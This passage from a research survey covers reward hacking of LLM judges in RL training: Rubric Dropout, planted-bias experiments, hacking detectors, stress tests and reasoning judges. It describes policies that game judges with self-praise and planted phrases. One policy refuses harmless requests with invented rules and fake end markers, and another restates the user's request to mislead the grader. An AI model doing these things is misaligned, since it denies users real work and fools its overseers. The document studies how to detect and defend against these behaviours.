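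### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the criteria as written but computes the reward from only some of them. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, and always keeps at least three. The same reduced rubric applies to all 16 answers to the prompt, so GRPO can still compare them. This is meant to stop a trick that satisfies one criterion from reliably raising the reward.

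If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, every answer's distance from its group's average shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f, on average. GRPO's division by the spread largely cancels that effect. What remains is noise, with variance

f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where δₖ is the difference between the answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict. Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.25 points on each of four. Both lead by 1 point in total, but the first has four times the variance. An advantage that depends on one trick therefore becomes a less reliable signal. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as a demonstrated mechanism.

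They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on RubricHub, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded the models' answers on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, Claude's score for the largest model on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The training and reference judges' scores had also diverged in the earlier result, which involved a different family of policies and a different reference judge.

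The table gives the reference judge's average scores, in percent, over steps 400–600.

| Policy | Test | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

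Dropout never lowered the average in this comparison, and the gains on ResearchQA were large. The medical gains are less certain. The largest, from 23.2 to 26.2 for the 4B model, appeared in only one of two runs with the same settings, and the other run scored 23.1. Nearly all the other results come from single runs.

Removing more criteria does not always help. In a medical test with the 8B model, dropout rates from 20% to 50% all improved the score, but 60% lowered it to 27.7. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most produced an even lower score, 27.0.

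Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so removing one criterion may leave a near-copy. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes such criteria together. It scored 0.8–2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, although the 2.8 depends on using the weaker of the two 4B runs.

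Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak on ResearchQA without dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. Stopping training at the right time would therefore have helped more than dropout, if the developer could tell when that was.

Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote, either. Yang and colleagues also used rubrics for their reference scores, so they did not test whether judges without a rubric would prefer the dropout policies to the untrained models.

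## Judges with a planted bias: measuring when hacking starts and whether detectors notice

Stopping a training run at the right time requires detecting when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why ordinary runs are a poor test of a hacking detector. True quality is not observed, so a rising score could mean that the answers are improving or that the model is exploiting the judge. Judges also have several biases at once. If a new answer has more headings, a friendlier closing and 200 extra words, nobody can tell from the score alone which change raised it. And because nobody knows at which step the hacking began, the timing of a detector's alarm cannot be checked.

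To solve this, they deliberately give the judge one extra bias and record how much reward it contributes. They call the test environment CHERRL.

### Biases that judges already have

Studies of model judges repeatedly report biases toward length, flattery, self-praise and certain surface formats. Wang and colleagues cite training runs in which policies exploited the first three. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reported a length bias in creative writing, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) reported sycophancy, and *Generative RLHF-V* (2025) reported self-praise. In Scale AI's medical runs, answers nearly tripled in length while judges without a rubric rated them less accurate. Format alone can sway a judge, as when the mathematics judges accepted the heading "Solution" with no solution after it.

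Self-praise is any statement that the answer is good, such as a closing line claiming that it meets every requirement. Judges can also mark an answer down for admitting a weakness. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) asked a model to link two words with a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair occurs in a familiar phrase, and to list reasons why each link might be invalid. The grader, GPT-5-mini, read the whole response, including the criticism. Optimising for the grader's score generally taught the model to vouch for its links instead of criticising them.

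### A clean score plus a bonus

Wang and colleagues write a judge's score for an answer as

score = true quality + bias + noise,

where the bias term combines everything the judge likes for the wrong reasons. In an ordinary run, only the total is visible. CHERRL builds the training reward from two parts that it records separately:

training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus.

The clean score, between 0 and 1, comes from a judge that applies the prompt's rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds the planted feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.3 therefore earns 0.8 if it has the feature, more than a better answer that scores 0.6 without it.

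Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO. The prompts came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, a set of instructions with constraints that a checker can test. The researchers planted one of four features in each run:

- particular words, such as "empower" in VerInstruct or the closing phrase "feel free" in HealthBench;
- a warm tone, such as a polite or reassuring closing;
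- self-praise;
- a fixed format, in which the answer has exactly three parts.

The clean score still includes any biases Qwen3.5-27B itself has. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 sampled training steps by hand and differed from the clean judge by 0.095 on average, which is small compared with a bonus of 0.5. But they used the same rubrics as the judge, so this check could not reveal anything the rubrics left out. The clean judge also supplies part of the reward, so the policy could have exploited it too. A reference judge kept out of training would avoid this problem.

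### Defining the onset

The researchers date the start of hacking with two measurements. The first is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. Since the bonus adds either 0.5 or nothing, this gap is half the share of answers that earn it. The second is the share of high-scoring answers that match a fixed text pattern for the planted feature. They average both over five neighbouring steps.

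The onset is the first step at which both measurements reach their thresholds. To avoid depending on one arbitrary pair of thresholds, Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations. They used gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which correspond to 16%, 20% and 24% of answers earning the bonus, and paired each with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% among high-scoring answers. They took the most common result as the official onset and the earliest and latest results as its range.

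This rule identifies when the planted feature spreads, whether or not the clean score falls, so harm has to be measured separately. The table gives scores on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the VerInstruct runs, and on HealthBench for the others.

| Training data | Planted feature | Onset (range) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
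| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |

The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight settings. It did not pick up the warm tone on VerInstruct or the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because answers with those features were rare there.

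Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three VerInstruct runs with hacking ended below their starting score. On HealthBench, the runs with planted words and tone ended slightly above the starting score but lost most of the gain from clean training. Self-praise did the most damage on both datasets even though the policy discovered it last, so how early hacking starts does not indicate how much harm it will do.

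A general-purpose benchmark could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares answers to difficult chat prompts, the VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the cleanly trained one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style also misled Arena-Hard's judge. But the style did not always help. The HealthBench policy with self-praise scored 8.5, against 10.6 for its clean counterpart.

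Three of the researchers also checked whether people could see the onset. Two rated high-scoring answers from 0 (no sign of the planted feature) to 2 (a dominant feature) without knowing the training step, and the third settled disagreements. For self-praise on VerInstruct, every sampled answer from 10 to 30 steps before the onset range already showed the feature, with an average rating of 1.6. For words on HealthBench, the average was 1.1 both before and after. High-scoring answers are the most likely to contain the feature because the bonus helped raise their scores, so a reader who looks only at those answers can notice it early. The official onset dates are best read as when the habit became common, and a detector that differs from them by ten steps is not necessarily wrong.

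### Why some biases surface early

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. They explain it by how often the feature already occurs in good answers, which they measure with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. Take an invented sample of 200 answers:

| Answers | With the feature | Without it | Odds |
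|---|---|---|---|
| 100 good | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 100 poor | 32 | 68 | 0.47 |

The odds ratio is 0.25/0.47, or 0.53. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in poor answers than in good ones.

Self-praise had the lowest ratios, 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench, and its hacking started latest. The fixed format on VerInstruct came next, with a ratio of 0.86 and hacking from step 301. The other three runs had ratios from 0.91 to 1.09, and all began hacking by step 116. The proposed explanation is that if good answers tend to contain the feature anyway, a policy learning to write them keeps earning the bonus. If the feature tends to appear in poor answers, the policy has to move away from what the clean score rewards to earn it.

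Six runs are weak evidence for such a pattern. The rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83, but if the two were unrelated, six runs would still give a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. Much of the correlation also comes from a single feature, self-praise, which had low ratios and late onsets on both datasets.

Further runs with a smaller and a larger bonus weaken the case. The table compares the two settings that the researchers repeated.

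| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: ratio | Onset | Words on HealthBench: ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

Wang and colleagues say the relationship held at every bonus size, but at 0.3 and 1.0 the format had the higher ratio and still took hold much later. If the ratio is computed over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the format has the higher ratio at all three sizes.

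The explanation also has a flaw, because training can favour the feature from the first step even when the ratio is low. In the invented sample, 38% of the answers with the feature are good, compared with 54% of those without it. Suppose good answers have an average clean score of 0.8 and poor ones 0.2. Answers with the feature then average about 0.1 less than the others, and the bonus of 0.5 more than makes up for that.

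How often the policy writes the feature in the first place is probably at least as important. The odds ratio doesn't measure this frequency, since a feature in 2% of answers can have the same ratio as one in 20%. Exposure, the measure that predicted which trick a mathematics policy would exploit first, does include it. The researchers also cite the feature's rarity to explain why no hacking developed in two settings.

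### Why the rigid format spread slowly

After the onset, the frequency of the planted features rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed format. Wang and colleagues call this second stage "exploitability". With the standard bonus, the closing words on HealthBench went from 20% of answers at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The fixed format on VerInstruct reached 20% at step 171 but only 30% at step 311, on a smoothed measure.

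To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with the words, 98.7% of the time with the tone and 95% of the time with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the format. A small model evidently has trouble following a fixed three-part structure throughout an answer, and a failed attempt earns no bonus.

However, a success rate of 66% seems too high to be the only reason the feature took 140 steps to climb from 20% to 30%. VerInstruct's prompts contain their own constraints, and a fixed layout may often have broken them and lowered the clean score. A single slow run is not enough to separate the two explanations.

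A larger bonus did not make the format spread sooner either. The format reached 30% at step 311 or 312 whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. GRPO may partly explain this, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels out the size of the bonus when the clean scores in a group are equal. On HealthBench, the words did spread sooner with a larger bonus, passing 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with 1.0.

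This also casts doubt on the finding that the format's official onset comes earlier with larger bonuses. If the gap thresholds stayed the same, a gap of 0.08 would require 27% of answers to earn a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. The official onset would then come earlier even if the format spread at the same rate.

### An agent that reads the training log

Because CHERRL provides known start points for hacking, Wang and colleagues could test a detector against them. Their detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language-model agent that sees only what an ordinary developer would: the prompts, rubrics and answers, the step at which the policy wrote each answer, and the total reward. It does not see the clean score or the bonus.

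The agent chooses what to read and can run its own analysis code. In successful cases, it worked in roughly this order:

1. Sample answers from early, middle and late in training.
2. Pick out a suspicious habit, such as a closing phrase that has become common.
3. Count how often it occurs at a range of steps, to find where it starts to rise.
4. Read that stretch of the log closely.
5. Report an onset with supporting evidence, or finish without an alarm if no suspicion holds up.

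A planted phrase, like the stock reassurance from Anthropic's chatbots, can look harmless in a single answer, so the agent needs to compare answers from different stages of training. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more questions becomes suspicious if it appears occasionally at step 50 and in nearly every answer at step 150.

The researchers compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models, and with two simpler monitors. Both monitors read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and one also received the reward. The table shows each detector's total error over the six hacked runs. The third column counts only the distance outside the onset range.

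| Detector | Total error (steps) | Error outside the range | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Simple monitor | 217 | 172 | 3 |
| Simple monitor with reward | 300 | 255 | 3 |

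The best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Its errors totaled 120 steps, 82 of them on the slow-spreading format, whereas naming the same step for every run would give a total error of at least 964. The simple monitors' totals cover only the three VerInstruct runs, because those monitors raised no alarm on any HealthBench run.

The detection agent's special tools and procedure contributed less than the table suggests. Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus used the same model as the best detection agent, and its total error was higher only because of one run, VerInstruct with planted words. On that run, Claude Code was 104 steps late and the detection agent was 16 steps late. Over the other five runs, Claude Code's total error was slightly smaller, at 94 steps compared with the detection agent's 104.

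The agent was also better at identifying when hacking started than at identifying which bias was being exploited. For the closing-words bias on HealthBench, one version of the agent blamed growing length and the other blamed self-praise, although both cited the right phrase as evidence. For the warm-tone bias, they blamed padding and wordiness. A developer who trusted these diagnoses might fix the wrong part of the judge.

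The most serious gap is that Wang and colleagues report no test on clean runs, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown. All six test runs contained hacking, so a detector that raised an alarm on every log would also have missed nothing. Logs of clean runs already existed, from training without a planted feature and from the two settings in which the policy never exploited one.

The agent also read each log after training had finished, when it could compare the first answers with the fully developed habit. A developer trying to stop a run in time would have only the log up to that point. When the agent could make only a few tool calls, it often put the onset near the end of the log, where the habit was most obvious. In one development run, a different model compared only the first and last steps and reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116.

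More testing would be cheap. The best version used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about 5 cents per log, compared with around $1.50 for Claude Code with Sonnet or Opus. Natural biases may be harder to find than planted ones because they can be weaker, overlap with each other and lack a specific phrase to count.

### Stress tests that separate form from content

Another way to look for hacking is to alter an answer and see how the judge's score changes. An Evaluator Stress Test alters form and content separately. For example, it might remove headings and self-praise while keeping every claim, or make a key claim false while keeping the style. If the score falls more when the decoration is removed than when the answer is made wrong, it depends too heavily on form.

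This does not require a known onset or a long log, and it tests cause and effect more directly than counting phrases does. However, it is hard to change only one thing at a time. For example, deleting a heading can also lower the quality of a long answer by making it harder to follow.

The evidence for how well the tests work is confusing. A 2026 version of the paper that introduces them, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% in reinforcement learning. This would mean about one alarm in five was false and nearly one hack in five went unnoticed. But an earlier version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports the same two figures for a different method, a combination of six detectors that includes no stress tests.

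Those six detectors look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, unusual sequences of actions and interference with the reward code. Two of them compare the proxy reward with a true objective that the researchers defined for each game or simulation, so they have the same limitation as the high-reward, low-success check in the key-and-door experiments. Three experts labelled the 2,156 episodes in the test set. Each of the other 13,091 episodes counted as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, so they calculated precision and recall from the expert labels alone.

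Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes were hacks, the two figures would imply false alarms on about 5.6% of honest episodes. If the same detector were used on a training run in which only 1% of episodes were hacks, about 87% of its alarms would be false. This is why it matters that the log-reading agent was not tested on clean runs.

A policy can learn to exploit any detector whose verdict enters its reward, including a good detector used as a penalty during training.

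### Optimising a prompt to expose the exploit

The log-reading agent can find hacking only after it has happened. Biddulph and Carroll look for exploits by optimising the model's system prompt, the written instructions it receives before each task, instead of training its parameters. If a trick raises the reward, the optimised prompt should describe it in plain language.

They used an existing method, GEPA, with two language models. The executor does the tasks, and the optimizer rewrites the executor's prompt.

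1. The executor answers a small batch of tasks under one of the candidate prompts.
2. The optimizer reads the prompt, the tasks, the answers and their rewards, and proposes a revision.
3. The executor repeats the batch with the revised prompt. If the average reward has risen, the revision is tested on separate validation tasks and joins the candidates.
4. The next prompt to revise comes from those that score best on at least one validation task. This keeps a promising idea alive even if its average is still low.

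When the budget runs out, the final prompt is the one with the highest average reward on the validation tasks. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the optimizers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

The researchers tested the method on three tasks with known exploits. The first was the word-chain task with the biased grader. The second used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by choosing that answer. In the third, users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and a summary of their past conversations showed how much they trusted AI. The model earned a reward for agreeing with trusting users but had to give sceptical users a sensible answer.

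Biddulph and Carroll measured detection only on answers in which the model had exploited the reward, checking how often a judge could find a clear statement of the exploit in the system prompt. For comparison, they trained the same executor by reinforcement learning and looked for such statements in its written reasoning. Among models that hacked often, the optimised prompts revealed the exploit more consistently than the written reasoning did. The judges' decisions about whether a model had hacked and whether the text revealed it matched human labels 88% of the time, close to the 93% rate at which the two human raters agreed with each other.

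These tasks make hacking easier to detect from prompts than from reasoning. A model can carry out each exploit without working anything out, so its reasoning need not mention the exploit, whereas a prompt must contain the instruction to change the executor's behaviour. For complicated exploits, such as those in coding tasks, the researchers expect reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt. The measure also covers only answers with hacking, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

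Prompts also have the practical advantage that people can edit them, whereas the log-reading agent only reports a problem. When a language model that knew the exploit deleted the instructions for it and kept the useful ones, the training reward fell, hacking became less common and true reward rose. A developer could also use the discovery of an exploit to repair the reward before training, for instance by hiding the self-criticism from the word-chain grader.

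However, a reward may still be exploitable even if the search finds no exploit. In two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so training may find tricks that the search misses. Reinforcement learning also used roughly 20 to 160 times as many executor calls as the search did. The optimizers seemed to avoid suggesting cheating, so in most of the experiments the researchers told them to look for exploits. Showing the optimizer answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning also helped on at least one task, but that requires the training run the developer may have hoped to avoid.

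An optimised prompt may also leave out bad behaviour that the executor shows without being told to. An earlier version of the word-chain task asked for self-criticism less forcefully, and the executor rarely criticised itself under any prompt. It was therefore already benefiting from the exploit without the optimised prompts having to mention it.

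## Judges that reason before scoring: a policy that also fooled the reference judge

A developer can try to build a judge that is harder to exploit instead of searching for exploits. A reasoning judge writes out its thinking before it gives a score, so it can check claims and notice omissions. Such judges usually do better than ordinary ones on fixed tests. In Zhou's mathematics experiments, a judge that first had to write down its own answer accepted almost no wrong answers. More thinking might also help a judge of essays or advice.

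*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested reasoning judges in full training runs. Training with these judges produced policies that a much stronger reference judge rated highly. But one of the highest-rated policies had learned to refuse harmless requests and invent rules to justify the refusals.

### Small judges trained to copy a large one

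The study follows the design of Gao and colleagues, in which one model's scores count as the truth. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI reasoning model that Scale AI used as its stronger training judge. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to about 164,000 answers to general chat instructions. Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores.

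The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, which had at most 8 billion parameters, trained in two stages.

1. In distillation, the judge learns to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its score.
2. In reinforcement learning, the judge predicts a score ŝ for an answer that the reference judge scored s, and earns 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81. Giving a 6 instead of a 9 earns 0.89. An output without a valid score earns −1.

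The second stage mainly fixed formatting. It cut the share of unusable outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

GRPO then trained three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The reference judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 separate instructions.

In preliminary runs, policies wrote outputs designed to win high scores. The researchers therefore marked in the judges' prompt where the policy's output began and ended, and told the judges to treat any output designed to win a high score as very poor.

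### Judges that scored without reasoning

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their training judge. But the reference judge's scores had fallen badly by the end of training for every policy, whatever the size of its training judge. A larger training judge generally allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge did not prevent it.

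Wang found a similar delay with judges that answered only yes or no. With the smaller policy, the judge's false-positive rate moved 30% of the way from its starting level to 100% in 14 steps for a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 17 for one with 3 billion and 49 for one with 7 billion. The largest of these judges was also harder to fool overall, but those runs lasted at most 250 steps.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies with the 14B judge. One was a KL penalty with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, a range that includes the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, but the Llama policy hacked the judge at every setting. For the other, the reference judge wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14B judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policies. The policies hacked this judge too.

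### Agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policy, the researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the reference judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
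| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High scores |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than full effort |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | More hacking than with medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Hacking |

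Policies hacked the judge that agreed most with the reference judge. Three judges scored about 86, within 0.1 of each other, but led to three different outcomes. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge less than the plain 14B judge did, yet the policies trained with the 4B judge ended with far higher reference scores.

### What the high-scoring policy wrote

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the training judge's scores and the reference judge's scores rose together. The reference scores climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. The two scores did not rise together with a 1.7B reasoning judge. Policies trained against that judge still hacked it, though less severely than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

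Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge. In one example, from step 1,100, a user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which personal habits to change in order to succeed. The policy wrote no essay. Its output had five parts:

1. a refusal that cited a platform rule
2. a marker suggesting that the answer had ended
3. a comment, in the third person, praising the refusal
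4. an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for
5. repeated assurances that refusing was correct.

In its written reasoning, the reference judge treated the invented rule as real. It concluded that the refusal was appropriate, found no attempt at manipulation and gave the output a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently across the roughly 100 outputs the researchers inspected.

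Reasoning may have made this trick more effective, because a judge that considers whether a request is allowed needs to know the rules, and here the policy had supplied them. A fake end marker can also make the praise that follows look like someone else's verdict. The trick is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text it is supposed to evaluate as an instruction or a fact about the task.

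The sudden rise in scores suggests that the policy learned the strategy late in training. The published example comes from after the rise, so it doesn't show whether the slower, earlier gains were real improvements.

The researchers tried to fix the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, by changing the format, content and structure of its prompt. They also described the pattern specifically and added rules to the system message, which is supposed to take priority over other text. The judge still failed to detect the strategy, even though OpenAI had trained it with prompt injection in mind.

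### A benchmark with a different judge

The policy also did well on version 2 of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same prompt. The table shows style-adjusted win rates against the baselines, which are Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for hard prompts. The pairwise policy is another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

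| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

Both policies started from a model with 8 billion parameters. On creative writing, they scored far above a fine-tuned Llama almost nine times as large, and above GPT-4.1. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise policy won 99.2% of comparisons on creative writing and 97.2% on hard prompts.

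In pairwise training, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. Scoring eight answers separately takes eight judgments, but comparing every pair takes at least 28, and pairwise training took about six times as long. Liu and colleagues therefore ran only a small pairwise experiment. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge on 90.0% of pairs, and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it in the familiar way, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge also earned high scores from the reference judge.

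The pairwise policy attempted the task but also changed what the task required. In one example, the user asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot from a video every ten seconds. The policy supplied a script, then restated the request with added demands about headings, wording and the last word of the answer, all of which its own answer met. GPT-4.1 mistook these demands for the user's and marked down the competing answer for ignoring them.

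Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging. It did so here, but its answer followed the invented demands and repeated the policy's code almost line for line. Answering first had worked against Zhou's wrong arithmetic, but here the policy's output had changed which question the judge answered. Hiding the policy's output until the judge has written its own answer would block this trick, although the judge would still have to read the output eventually.

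### Why distillation mattered

Reasoning alone did not produce the high reference scores. The judges trained only by reinforcement learning also reasoned before scoring, but without access to the reference judge's reasoning during training. Policies learned to fool them but not the reference judge. With a Qwen3-4B reasoning judge that had no extra training, rewards rose quickly while reference scores barely improved.

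Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. Their results also support a less favorable interpretation, that a distilled judge may copy the reference judge so closely that a trick which works on one also works on the other. The policy would then still be hacking its judge, and distillation would have made the hack transfer to the reference judge.

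The results for reasoning effort fit either interpretation. The low-effort judge wrote an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, the medium-effort judge 200 and the high-effort judge 982. More reasoning was associated with better reference scores, but a small judge can also copy more of the reference judge's habits from longer reasoning. The low-effort judge was also trained on fewer examples, about 125,000 compared with 164,000 for the high-effort judge.

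The policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which none of the judges learned from, so copying can't be the whole explanation. The strategy evidently works on more than one model, but both of the fooled judges came from OpenAI and may share weaknesses that other developers' models lack.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found nearly the opposite about reasoning. It trained policies to write stories, using Qwen3 judges that compared two stories either directly or after reasoning. The reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. On existing stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judges did. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge.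 Across all eight, the policies trained with direct judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

These reasoning judges had no reference reasoning to imitate, so they resemble the undistilled judges that Liu and colleagues' policies hacked. The reference judge also answered without reasoning, so in both studies the training judges that did best were built like the reference judge. Raychev and colleagues say that some of the advantage may come from this similarity rather than from better writing. They had a different, larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it preferred the direct judge's policy in 42, which is too close to half to support either side. In one setting, 94% of that policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line.

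Another option is to show the judge an opponent's criticism instead of having it reason for longer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy trained alone quickly hacked a weaker judge. When a critic argued against the policy's answers, the judge stayed useful throughout training. The policy hacked an even weaker judge faster, but an extra round of debate compensated for this.

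### When the reference judge is wrong too

In the medical and mathematics cases, hacking appeared as a gap between the training judge's scores and the reference judge's. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy produced no such warning, because both scores rose. The reference judge defines quality in this design, so by that measure the policy improved enormously, even though the person who asked for an essay got nothing.

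The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, never scored the policy during training, but it was still not independent, because the policy trained for 1,100 steps against a judge that had been trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. A reference panel of judges from several developers, like the one in Scale AI's medical experiments, would be less closely tied to the training judge. Even so, judges from different developers can accept the same errors, as they did in Zhou's panels. Liu and colleagues suggest using several judges and updating them to catch new tricks, but they did not test either idea.

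Counting refusals would have exposed the first policy, since most of the instructions were presumably harmless, but not the pairwise policy, which gave the user a script. To find that trick, someone had to read past the answer and notice that the request had changed.

The study reports no systematic human grading, so it doesn't establish how much worse the answers became for users or what share of all outputs contained the trick. The detailed examples come only from Llama policies. The two Qwen policies did not perform as well, which the researchers attribute to the different starting models. The study reports testing a KL penalty only with a non-reasoning judge. With a reasoning judge, a penalty might have made it harder for the Llama policy to reach such unusual text.

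### Searches that fooled an evaluator

This kind of failure can happen without reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which a search kept whatever a model evaluator scored well.

ACES was a system for creating varied Python puzzles. One language model wrote a puzzle meant to require certain skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. Another read the code and labelled the skills it actually required, and the system filed the puzzle under those labels. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding long comments saying the code needed skills that it didn't. The labelling model included those skills in its labels, so the collection appeared to cover many skills while containing simple, unrelated scripts. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

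Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a chatbot respond unsafely. A reward model estimated the probability that each response was unsafe, and the search kept and altered the prompts with the highest estimates. Some of the prompts were so unusual that the reward model misclassified safe responses as unsafe, so the collection filled up with attacks that did not work. A judge that compared responses was harder to fool than one that scored them separately.

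Neither repair carries over easily to Liu and colleagues' policies. Stripping comments from a program doesn't change what it does, but a chat answer has no reliable boundary between its content and remarks meant for the judge. Their pairwise experiment also shows that, given enough time, a policy can learn to fool a judge that compares answers.

### Policies that reason about their grader

An output addressed to a judge doesn't prove that the policy has any concept of a judge. GRPO could have reinforced the invented rules only because they scored well, as it did with a lone bracket in the mathematics experiments.

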